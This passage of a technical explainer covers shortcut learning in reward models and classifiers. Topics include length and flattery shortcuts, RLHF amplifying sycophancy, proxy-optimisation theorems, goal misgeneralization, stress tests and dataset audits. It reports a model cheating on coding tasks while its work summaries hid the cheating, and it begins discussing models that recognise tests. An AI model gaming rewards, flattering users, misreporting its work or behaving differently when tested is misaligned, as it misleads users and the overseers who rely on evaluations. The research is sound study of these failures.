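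$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into the probability that the person prefers $y^+$. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, that probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, it is 50% and the loss is 0.69.

The loss depends on which answer people chose but not on why. Suppose that in every comparison the chosen answer is one unit better and also one unit longer, because careful answers take more words. A reward model that computes $r = a \times \text{quality} + b \times \text{length}$ then has a loss of

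$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(a+b)}\big)$$

The loss depends only on the sum $a + b$, just as early case counts determined only $\beta - 1/D$ in the epidemic. A model that scores only quality ($a = 4$, $b = 0$) and one that scores only length ($a = 0$, $b = 4$) both have a loss of 0.018. A language model trained against the one that scores length would learn to pad its answers.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats length, an agreeable tone and agreement with the user as shortcuts that a reward model can learn. If the chosen answers in the training data mostly agree with the user, agreement predicts which answer was chosen about as well as quality does.

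The loss also doesn't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt, because adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. This is harmless when choosing between answers to that prompt, but it means that scores for different prompts aren't necessarily comparable.

Developers then train the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

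The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving. The best possible solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose 10% of the original model's answers are padded, and the reward model scores padded answers one point too high but otherwise scores all answers the same. The share of padded answers rises to 23% with $\lambda = 1$, 45% with $\lambda = 0.5$, and 94% with $\lambda = 0.2$.

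Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive a general version of this result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. The shortfall from optimising an imperfect reward instead of the true one grows exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\lambda$. Their formulas describe ideal optimisation, but in their experiments standard training algorithms fell well short of the highest reward possible for a given KL. Best-of-$N$, a simpler method that generates $N$ answers from the unchanged language model and returns the highest-scoring one, came close to that maximum.

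### A planted phrase

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tested whether reward models would use an irrelevant cue. In a public dataset of human preferences between assistants' replies, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the chosen replies and 20% of the rejected ones. They had already trained the underlying language model to use the phrase often. For the test, they added the phrase to 30% of each group, so it no longer indicated which reply people preferred.

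A standard reward model trained with the phrase picked the preferred reply in 59.2% of test pairs, compared with 70.6% when trained without it. Its accuracy on collections from other sources fell by 5.8 points. The paper's own design, which splits the network's internal representation in two and computes the reward from only one part, lost 1.7 points on the original collection and 1.1 on the others.

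These training data favoured the shortcut. If the researchers added the phrase to each reply independently, 64% of the training pairs had it only on the chosen reply and 4% only on the rejected one. Choosing the reply with the phrase, and guessing when both or neither had it, would then be right 80% of the time, more often than the standard model was without the phrase. In the test, 42% of pairs would have the phrase on exactly one reply. A model that always chose the reply with the phrase in those pairs, and was as accurate as before on the rest, would score about 62%. The standard model scored slightly lower, so the phrase seems to have overridden most of what it had learned about the replies themselves.

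This test is better evidence about planted cues than about flattery. Yang and colleagues present it as a test of sycophantic phrasing, but the phrase doesn't express agreement with anything the user has said.

Their mathematics experiment shows that a reward model's accuracy on held-out data can be a poor guide to how it will perform as a training objective. A standard reward model picked the preferred solution in 67.9% of test pairs, and InfoRM, an earlier design meant to filter out irrelevant information, did so in 66.1%. The researchers then trained the same language model against each of them. The language model solved 66.9% of the test problems before this training, 67.8% after training against the standard reward model, and only 48.0% after training against InfoRM, whose scores diverged sharply from the true results.

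The baseline reward models in that experiment also gave lower scores to longer solutions, although reward models for conversation usually favour longer responses. But the measurement compared solutions to different problems, and the preference loss doesn't make scores comparable across problems. Some of the pattern may therefore have no effect on which solution to a given problem scores highest.

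Added phrases can change a reward model's preference even if nobody planted them in its training data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that preferred the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, 2 August 1776, to 4 July. Its preference reversed when the researchers added a warning to the correct answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and a sentence to the wrong one that called it helpful and safe. Neither answer's date had changed, but a warning that an answer may be misleading could be relevant to how good the answer is.

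### Reward models that agree until something optimises against them

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, applied the retraining test to reward models. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models, again with different seeds. They did this for three tasks and three model sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out examples. Among the largest models that judged summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

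The reward models' scores diverged when the researchers used one model to choose the best of up to 64 summaries. The other models scored the chosen summary lower than the model that chose it did. Some drop is inevitable, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate. But the drop was significantly larger for models with a different pretraining seed from the choosing model than for those with the same seed. Models with the same pretraining therefore shared some of their errors, and choosing the highest-scoring summary favored summaries that those errors overrated. The difference between same-seed and different-seed models persisted in the larger models.

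The researchers also trained a language model against one of the reward models and had pairs of reward models rank its summaries during training. The rankings agreed less and less, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. The optimisation produced summaries on which the reward models disagreed, even though they were near-optimal and interchangeable by the usual test.

An obvious response is to average several reward models. Write the score from model $m$ as

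$$r_m = r^* + b + e_m$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error that all the models share, and $e_m$ is specific to one model. Averaging shrinks the errors $e_m$ but leaves $b$ unchanged. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that training against an average approaches the results of training against the true reward if the errors are unbiased, but not if the models share them. Eisenstein and colleagues had already observed both effects. Averages worked better than single models, especially across pretraining seeds. Even so, assistants overused formulaic layouts, and summaries became too long when the reward was for quality and too short when it was for factual accuracy.

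### How preference training amplifies flattery

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human preferences. Favoring agreement with the user is likely to be a shared error, because people may prefer responses that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when RLHF makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief.

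Let $p$ be the share of the original model's replies that agree with the false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over those replies, and $m_0$ the same average over replies that correct the user. Ideal training changes the share that agree by

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Flattery increases if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If a model almost never agrees with the false belief, the factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, so training has little flattery to amplify.

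Strong optimisation can increase flattery even if the reward model scores corrections higher on average. Suppose 10% of replies agree with the user and the rest correct the user. Of the agreeing replies, 95% score $-1$ and 5% score 2, for an average of $-0.85$, while every correction scores 0. With $\lambda = 1$, training reduces the share of agreeing replies from 10% to about 7%. Stronger optimisation, with $\lambda = 0.5$, raises their share to 24%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few that score 2.

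The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding pressure from the user to factual questions. In one version the user suggested a wrong answer, and in another the user disputed the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers had told the model whether to agree or correct, so its replies may differ from those it would write without that instruction.

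Shapira and colleagues then used best-of-$N$ on replies from a different model. As $N$ grew, flattery increased on the prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and decreased on the others. This follows almost mathematically from selecting high scores, so the 30–40% figure is more informative. A model fully trained with RLHF also flattered users more often than it had before that training. They also cite a public account in which OpenAI attributed a decline in a deployed model's behaviour to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals.

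The paper traces the bias to the people who compare the replies, who may find agreement more supportive or share the user's misconception. If so, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, but the paper doesn't test this. A reward model that favours flattery because its labellers do has learned the data correctly, so retraining it with another seed won't remove the bias.

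### What happens to the attributes a reward leaves out

A reward can also measure some things accurately and omit others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes this case mathematically, using the example of a recommender system whose designers care about advertising income, meaningful interactions, varied content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four quantities, but the sum of their squares can't exceed 100 because users' attention and screen space are limited. Well-being and variety are hard to measure, so the designers reward only income and interactions.

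Suppose the system starts with 3 units of each rewarded quantity and 6.4 of each omitted one, and none can fall below zero:

| Each rewarded quantity | Each omitted quantity | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete reward helps at first. The true value then falls below where it started, although the reward is still rising.

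The general model makes these assumptions:

- The true value $U$ depends on $L$ attributes of the world and increases with each of them.
- A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also increases with every attribute, so each attribute uses up some of a shared resource.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The reward, or proxy, increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
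- The system eventually raises the proxy as far as possible, and nobody changes the proxy along the way.

If the system settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resource to increase a rewarded attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final.

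How bad that state is depends on the minimum and on the shape of $U$. By the main theorem, optimisation will push the true value below any chosen level $u$ if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when the set of possible states with $U(s) \ge u$ is compact for every $u$. Roughly, this condition means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or leaves the world in a bad state.

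In an example with two attributes, $s_1 + s_2 \le 0$ and the true value is $U = -e^{-s_1} - e^{-s_2}$, so each attribute matters more as it becomes scarcer. The true value is $-2$ when both attributes start at zero. A system that maximises $s_1$ lowers $s_2$ as far as it can. If the minimum of $s_2$ is $-1$, the true value falls to $-3.1$, and if the minimum is $-5$, it falls to $-148$. If $U = s_1 + s_2$ instead, the compactness condition fails, and the true value stays at zero however far the system goes because each gain in $s_1$ offsets the loss in $s_2$.

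The theorem depends most on the assumption that the system can always turn a loss in an omitted attribute into a gain in a rewarded one. In practice, attributes may depend on each other. If users click less when every recommendation looks the same, a system rewarded for clicks can earn more reward by keeping some variety, even though variety itself isn't rewarded. The theorem excludes such links, so it describes what happens once a system is capable enough to get the clicks without the variety, but it doesn't estimate how much capability that takes.

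### When a catastrophic proxy exists

Including every attribute in a proxy isn't enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's (2026) criticism that the earlier model considers only proxies that omit an attribute. The paper studies proxies that increase with every attribute but may trade one against another at the wrong rate.

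Their result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the set of possible states is bounded, unlimited optimisation of some proxy of this kind is guaranteed to bring the true value down to $\eta$ or lower exactly when the frontier contains a state worth $\eta$ or less. In the recommender example, the frontier contains a state with 10 units of advertising income and none of anything else. Optimising a proxy that includes all four quantities but greatly overvalues income could therefore reduce the true value to 10, which is worse than the 14.1 that results from omitting two of them. It could not reduce all four to zero, because that state isn't on the frontier.

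Cross and colleagues also consider a check on how often a proxy disagrees with people's values. In their example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the collision 1.0 is correct in three cases out of four, yet a strong optimiser would choose the collision. More generally, if people regard no state as perfect, a check that allows even one mismatch lets through some proxy whose optimisation leads to the worst state.

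These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist but, as the paper acknowledges, not that training is likely to produce one. A function that is right everywhere except at one disastrous point is complicated, so a model with a simplicity bias is unlikely to learn it. But a reward model's errors can be simple. For example, "longer is better" may be nearly right for the answers in the training data and very wrong for the longest answer a language model can write.

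### The right reward and the wrong goal

Training can also produce an unintended goal even when the reward is correct and complete. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent takes actions and receives rewards, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training earn the same reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that goes to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin in CoinRun, a game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin.

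This agent got a low score from a sound reward, unlike a flattering language model, which gets a high score from a faulty one. The agent also kept its skills, which distinguishes goal misgeneralization from an ordinary breakdown, where an agent gets stuck or moves at random. A skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

Either "go right" or "go to the wall at the end" could explain the agent's behaviour, so the researchers made the wall permeable to test which it had learned. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Another component of the agent, used in training, predicted future reward. Its predictions were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The component that chose actions had learned to move right, while the one that predicted reward had learned to associate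 reward with the wall.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Varied training helped less when it separated the two goals less clearly. In a maze game, the researchers placed cheese at random within a region around the top right corner. Agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, presumably because going to the corner still brought them close to the cheese.

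*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah and colleagues, describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The agent was rewarded only for visiting the spheres in the correct order, but following the partner earned the same reward. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop.

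### Whether this happens outside small test worlds

Much of this evidence comes from games that researchers changed to make an agent fail. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples give little information about how likely it is in practice. The agent with the spheres is a partial exception because other researchers had built it to study imitation, but it still failed only after someone introduced a misleading partner.

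Some later work is also limited to small environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a way of choosing training levels and checks carefully that its failing agents remain capable and pursue the unintended goal, but it uses only small maze games.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reproduces the CoinRun design with language models. The researchers trained the models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was correct for every training question, but the models learned to pursue the answer's position. Their behaviour also changed on kinds of questions they hadn't trained on. This shows that the effect isn't limited to video game agents, but not that it is common, because questions whose answer is always A are as artificial as CoinRun levels whose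 coin is always on the right.

Emergent misalignment occurs in much larger models and surprised the researchers who found it. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups it with goal misgeneralization as a case of training that generalises in an unintended way. However, a model that gives harmful answers to unrelated questions is less clearly pursuing a goal than the CoinRun agent is. Murray and colleagues found unwarranted contradictions and refusals in deployed assistants. These are the least contrived evidence, but they resemble misplaced habits more than goals pursued over many steps.

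Outsiders rarely know what a deployed system was rewarded for in training, so they can't easily tell whether it learned the wrong goal or was given the wrong reward. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. It may have learned to give informative answers because most of its training questions were harmless. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred answers like this one. In that case, the model had learned to do what it was rewarded for. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that some labellers had preferred the harmful answers and others had not.

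## Why testing before deployment misses the dependence

Suppose that a cue, such as the scenery behind an animal, points to the wrong answer in 0.5% of cases in the training distribution. A model that uses only the cue scores 99.5% on a held-out test. A sound model ignores the cue but misclassifies a few difficult cases, and scores 99.3%. Engineers who choose the model with the higher score will release the one that depends on the cue, so the test selects for the fault. In a setting where the cue is right only half the time, that model scores 50%, while the sound one still scores 99.3%.

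A bigger test makes the wrong choice more certain. With 1,000 test cases, the cue model makes about 5 mistakes and the sound model about 7. If their mistakes are independent, the cue model wins outright about two times in three. With 10,000 cases it wins 96% of the time, and with 100,000 practically always. Yet the sound model does better overall once a small share $q$ of the cases in use come from the new setting:

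$$99.5(1-q) + 50q < 99.3 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{0.2}{49.5} \approx 0.4\%$$

That is about one case in 250.

*Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that the best possible model for one distribution can be nearly perfect on it and still fail on another. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how often real models behave this way.

### Accuracy in training as a guide to accuracy elsewhere

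If shortcuts were behind many of the best held-out scores, we would expect the models with those scores to do worse in new settings. Experiments with many models usually find the opposite. Researchers train a large number of models for one task and plot each model's held-out accuracy against its accuracy in a new setting. The points tend to lie close to a rising line, a pattern that researchers call accuracy-on-the-line. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, credit John Miller and colleagues with first demonstrating it, across many datasets. The relation is

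$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{held-out}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. If $a = 2$, a model that scores 97.7% on the held-out test scores 84% in the new setting, and one that scores 99.9% scores about 94%. Every model loses accuracy, but the ranking stays the same. An engineer who chose the model with the best held-out score would then also have chosen the best one for the new setting. Many researchers concluded that features which help in training and harm elsewhere must be rare in practice.

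Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the line can come from averaging over very different cases. For their largest result, they trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Across the models, held-out accuracy and accuracy on the fifth collection had a correlation of 0.86.

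The researchers then searched for images that break the pattern. Their method, OODSelect, starts with a record of which models labelled which images correctly. It then adjusts a selection of images step by step to make the correlation as low as possible for a given selection size. On a selection of 55,000 X-rays, about three quarters of the collection, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models with better held-out scores tended to do worse on those images.

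The two correlations are compatible. Suppose model A has the better held-out score, and both models label 1,000 new X-rays:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among 750 selected X-rays | 600 (80%) | 630 (84%) |
| Correct among the other 250 | 230 (92%) | 150 (60%) |
| Correct overall | 830 (83%) | 780 (78%) |

Model A is worse on three quarters of the X-rays, but its lead on the other quarter is large enough to make it better on average.

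An MIT news article by Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, puts the finding more strongly, reporting that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second. The published experiment doesn't quite establish this. The models learned from four pooled collections instead of one hospital, and a correlation of −0.60 across 1,800 models allows many exceptions to the reversed order. The researchers also chose the images to make the correlation negative. In effect, they removed the quarter of the images on which better models had the clearest advantage, and those models tended to do worse on the rest.

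Several checks show that the selection was not just noise. The researchers used one group of models to find the images and another to measure the correlation. The correlation stayed negative even when the two groups had different designs, though its strength changed. Randomly chosen images gave a strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the reversal. Wrong labels could explain part of it, because a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often, and the check on difficult images doesn't fully rule this out.

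The affected selection ranged from 6% of a set of sketches to a quarter of the pictures from the wildlife cameras described earlier and about half of a collection of online comments. The result for the sketches suggests that accuracy-on-the-line sometimes holds for almost all of a dataset.

It is also unclear what the selected X-rays have in common. Of these, 68% showed abnormalities of the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% of the full collection. They also differed from the full collection in patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices. The seven-point difference is too small to identify the feature that misled the better models.

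### When the relation bends or reverses

In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) show what happens when the new setting contains the same kinds of case in different proportions. In one of their datasets, most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors. These typical pictures make up 90% of the training distribution, and the exceptions make up 10%. The new setting has equal numbers of each, so

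$$\text{acc}_{\text{held-out}} = 0.9\,M + 0.1\,E, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 0.5\,M + 0.5\,E$$

where $M$ is accuracy on typical pictures and $E$ is accuracy on exceptions. Suppose a change to the model raises $M$ by one point and lowers $E$ by $d$ points. Held-out accuracy rises if $d$ is less than 9, while accuracy in the new setting falls if $d$ is more than 1. Any exchange rate between 1 and 9 makes the model look better and perform worse. For example, raising $M$ from 90% to 94% and lowering $E$ from 70% to 50% raises the held-out score from 88% to 89.6%, but lowers the new score from 80% to 72%.

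Liang and colleagues trained 500 models on each of several datasets to see which exchange rates occur. When they plotted $E$ against $M$, the models lay along a curve instead of a line, whatever their design or length of training. In some parts of the curve, models that did better on typical pictures did consistently worse on exceptions. The curve bent more when they strengthened the association between the setting and the label. Methods that predict accuracy in a new setting from how often models agree overestimated it on such data.

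Sanyal and colleagues found that when models memorised errors in their training labels, those with higher held-out accuracy did worse on data without the shortcut. They trained more than 400 models on satellite pictures in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. With clean labels, the models with higher held-out accuracy also did better on pictures without the regional association. This relation became negative when the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained until the models fitted every one. For models that stopped short of fitting every label, the relation was positive but weaker than with clean labels. The shortcut alone therefore wasn't enough to reverse the relation in these experiments. The label noise was much heavier than most engineers would tolerate, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for how common it is.

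The mechanism is that a model can fit a mislabelled picture only by using some irrelevant detail of it. Each such detail does little harm on the training distribution, but a shift can change many of them at once. For a linear classifier that uses $k$ irrelevant features with equal weights of 1, the paper's theorem reduces to

$$P(\text{error after shift}) \ge 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

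This bound applies to a case that the classifier gets right before the shift. $C$ is the highest score it gives any case, $\gamma$ is how far the shift pushes each feature towards the wrong answer on average, and $\sigma$ is how much that push varies. With $C = 10$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the error rate is at least 12% for 25 irrelevant features, 89% for 50 and 99.9% for 100. More training data can increase the error rate after the shift. If the share of wrong labels stays the same, a larger dataset gives the classifier more of them to memorise. In the paper's simulations, held-out accuracy rose with the size of the dataset while accuracy after the shift fell.

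### Three kinds of stress test

Since one average can't reveal these failures, testers use stress tests, which D'Amour and colleagues group into stratified, shifted and contrastive ones.

A stratified test divides the cases into groups and reports accuracy for each, as Liang and colleagues did for typical pictures and exceptions. In the calculation at the start of this section, a test with 10,000 cases contains about 50 in which the cue disagrees with the right answer. The cue model gets all 50 wrong, and the sound model gets nearly all of them right. The held-out test therefore contains evidence of the dependence, but a tester needs to know which 50 cases to look at.

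A shifted test measures accuracy on data in which something has changed. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers to recognise five sounds. For each sound, they trained one classifier on recordings that also contained a second, unrelated sound, such as laughter with applause, and another on recordings without it. They then tested both classifiers on recordings with and without the second sound. Each score below is the average of the accuracy on the target sound and the accuracy on all the others, so guessing would give 0.5.

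| Target and companion | Trained with companion, tested with it | Trained with, tested without | Trained without, tested with | Trained without, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

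The classifier for liquids did little better than guessing on recordings without speech. Its counterpart, trained without speech, did equally well on both sets, so the recordings without speech weren't harder in general. The result for birds is less clear. The classifier trained without wind also scored about 0.08 lower on the recordings without wind, which could account for nearly half of the other classifier's drop of 0.18. A shifted test usually changes more than the feature of interest, and comparing classifiers in this way helps separate the effects.

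Accuracy can also fall after a shift because of a feature that never predicted the answer. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) describes a classifier trained only on pictures of people with black hair. It gave less confident predictions for people with grey hair, although hair colour had carried no information about the label. When hair colour correlated with gender in training and the test reversed that correlation, the predictions reversed too. Only the second case is a shortcut as defined here. A shifted test can reveal both problems, but they need different fixes.

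A contrastive test changes one feature of an input, leaves the rest alone and checks whether the output changes. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues added a source tag to an image of a Ferrari, and the model's label changed. Nothing else in the image was different, so the tag must have caused the new label. However, edited inputs may look unlike anything in training, so a model may respond to traces of the editing.

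Testers can run stratified and contrastive tests only on features they have named, because they have to sort the cases by the feature or edit it. Testing every combination of features is impractical, since thirty yes-or-no features define more than a billion groups, most of which would contain no test cases. A shifted test can reveal dependence on a feature nobody has named, but only if that feature changes between the two datasets. Chest drains, for instance, look much the same at two hospitals, so a model that relies on them could score well at both. Even when accuracy falls, the fall doesn't identify the feature. In a case study of question answering, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared results on shifted datasets with models' known shortcuts and found that the datasets differed greatly in how well they measured reliance on those shortcuts. A good score on one shifted dataset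 is therefore weak evidence unless the tester knows what the shift changes.

### Searching for features that nobody has named

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that influenced a model's answer, which makes them one way to look for unknown shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on planted signals, then checked whether explanation tools would reveal a signal to someone who didn't know about it. The tools did badly, especially with signals that have no visible outline, such as a blurred background. Some maps also highlighted a planted signal that the model did not use.

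A map of the image regions a model relied on shows where the evidence was but not what it was. A source tag in a corner is easy to spot on such a map, but scanner noise covers the whole image, so the map would show nothing unusual. People can also overlook visible features, as they did at first with the blue borders around aeroplanes.

Language models can also write out their reasoning, which seems to show more directly what their answers depend on. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer but its written reasoning gives only other grounds, the reasoning has left out a cue that affected the answer. Models can also cite evidence that played no part in their answer, as when they reason fluently about images nobody attached.

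A model's written account of its work can also mislead a careful reader. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on programming tasks that it could complete by cheating. Fable's descriptions of its work were so plausible that peralice first thought the automatic graders were wrong. But the descriptions gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, which hid the cheating from anyone who checked only the descriptions.

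Bolaños and colleagues tried to find shortcuts without relying on a model's own account. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide each recording into pieces a tenth of a second long, blank out different combinations, and record how the classifier's output changes.
2. Keep only the 10% of the recording that most affected the output.
3. Have six audio-language models describe what they hear in it.
4. Have a language model extract up to five recurring concepts for each target sound, and keep those on which at least three of the six models agree.

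Four of the five classifiers trained with a companion sound had learned it as a shortcut, according to the researchers' test. The method identified three of these shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for liquids. For birds, it produced "continuous sound" instead of wind. The dog classifier had not learned to use clocks as a shortcut, and the method correctly did not report them.

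This result is promising, but it comes from only five pairs of sounds, and the researchers had planted the shortcuts themselves. Someone who didn't already know the shortcuts would have a harder job. In the classifier trained without laughter, the concepts for applause also included "explosion", which was a mislabeled burst of clapping, and "beep", which was probably music that the blanking had cut short. Another concept, "crowd noise", could be a real shortcut or just part of what applause sounds like. Combining six audio models helped, since two of them contributed to only 9 of the 22 concepts that passed the final check. The method would still work poorly on a steady microphone hum, which affects every piece of a recording about equally.

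### Auditing the data before training

Another approach is to look for possible shortcuts in a dataset before training the final model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents one such audit, G-AUDIT, from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. For each recorded attribute of a case, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, G-AUDIT measures how much the attribute reveals about the label and tests whether a model can recover the attribute from the image. The measures come from *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version for medical images.

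The first measure, utility, is the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$. The second, detectability, is the mutual information between the attribute and $\hat{A}$, a network's guess at the attribute from the picture alone:

$$\text{utility} = I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A), \qquad \text{detectability} = I(A;\hat{A})$$

Utility is similar to a feature's predictivity, and detectability is similar to its availability. An attribute is a risk only if its utility and detectability are both high. For example, a hospital code that predicts cancer perfectly does no harm if nothing in the image reveals the hospital.

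If older patients have more cancer, a network could guess that a patient is old by recognising the cancer, even if the picture contains no other sign of age. When the disease affects how the picture looks, the audit therefore trains separate networks on the cancerous and harmless cases. All cases in a group have the same label, so the label can't help a network guess age.

The researchers audited a public collection of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, leaving out those with missing attributes. The label indicated whether the lesion was malignant.

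| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes with the highest combined risk describe the picture rather than the patient. Its original height and width have no medical meaning, but they probably indicate which camera or clinic it came from. A network could recover them even though the researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions.

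For comparison with a utility of 0.05, a yes-or-no attribute that matched an evenly split label 63% of the time would share about 0.05 bits of information with it. To find out how much harm such an association could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the pictures, gave it a chosen utility, and trained a classifier. They then tested it on pictures where the mark always indicated the wrong label. When the mark had the same utility as the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and the test completely reversed its association with the label.

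The audit can examine only attributes that someone has recorded. The paper suggests that it would automatically detect known problems such as chest drains, but it can do so only if the dataset records which patients have them. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a cancer clinic that places rulers beside lesions more often than a general clinic would. The attributes listed for the skin-lesion collection don't include rulers. Image size might lead an investigator to the clinic and then to the ruler, but the audit itself would not identify the ruler.

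A high score also doesn't prove that an attribute is a shortcut. Age may be a legitimate clue to cancer, so a doctor has to interpret the results. Because the audit measures one attribute at a time, it would miss two attributes that predict the label only together, like the first two inputs in the XOR problem.

### When a model recognises the test

A language model can also depend on signs that it is being tested. If every test contains such signs and ordinary use doesn't, comparing tests won't reveal this dependence.

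Suppose a model recognises a fraction $r$ of test cases as tests. It misbehaves at rate $a$ in those cases and at rate $b$ in the rest. The test then measures

$$m = r\,a + (1-r)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b \le \frac{m}{1-r}$$

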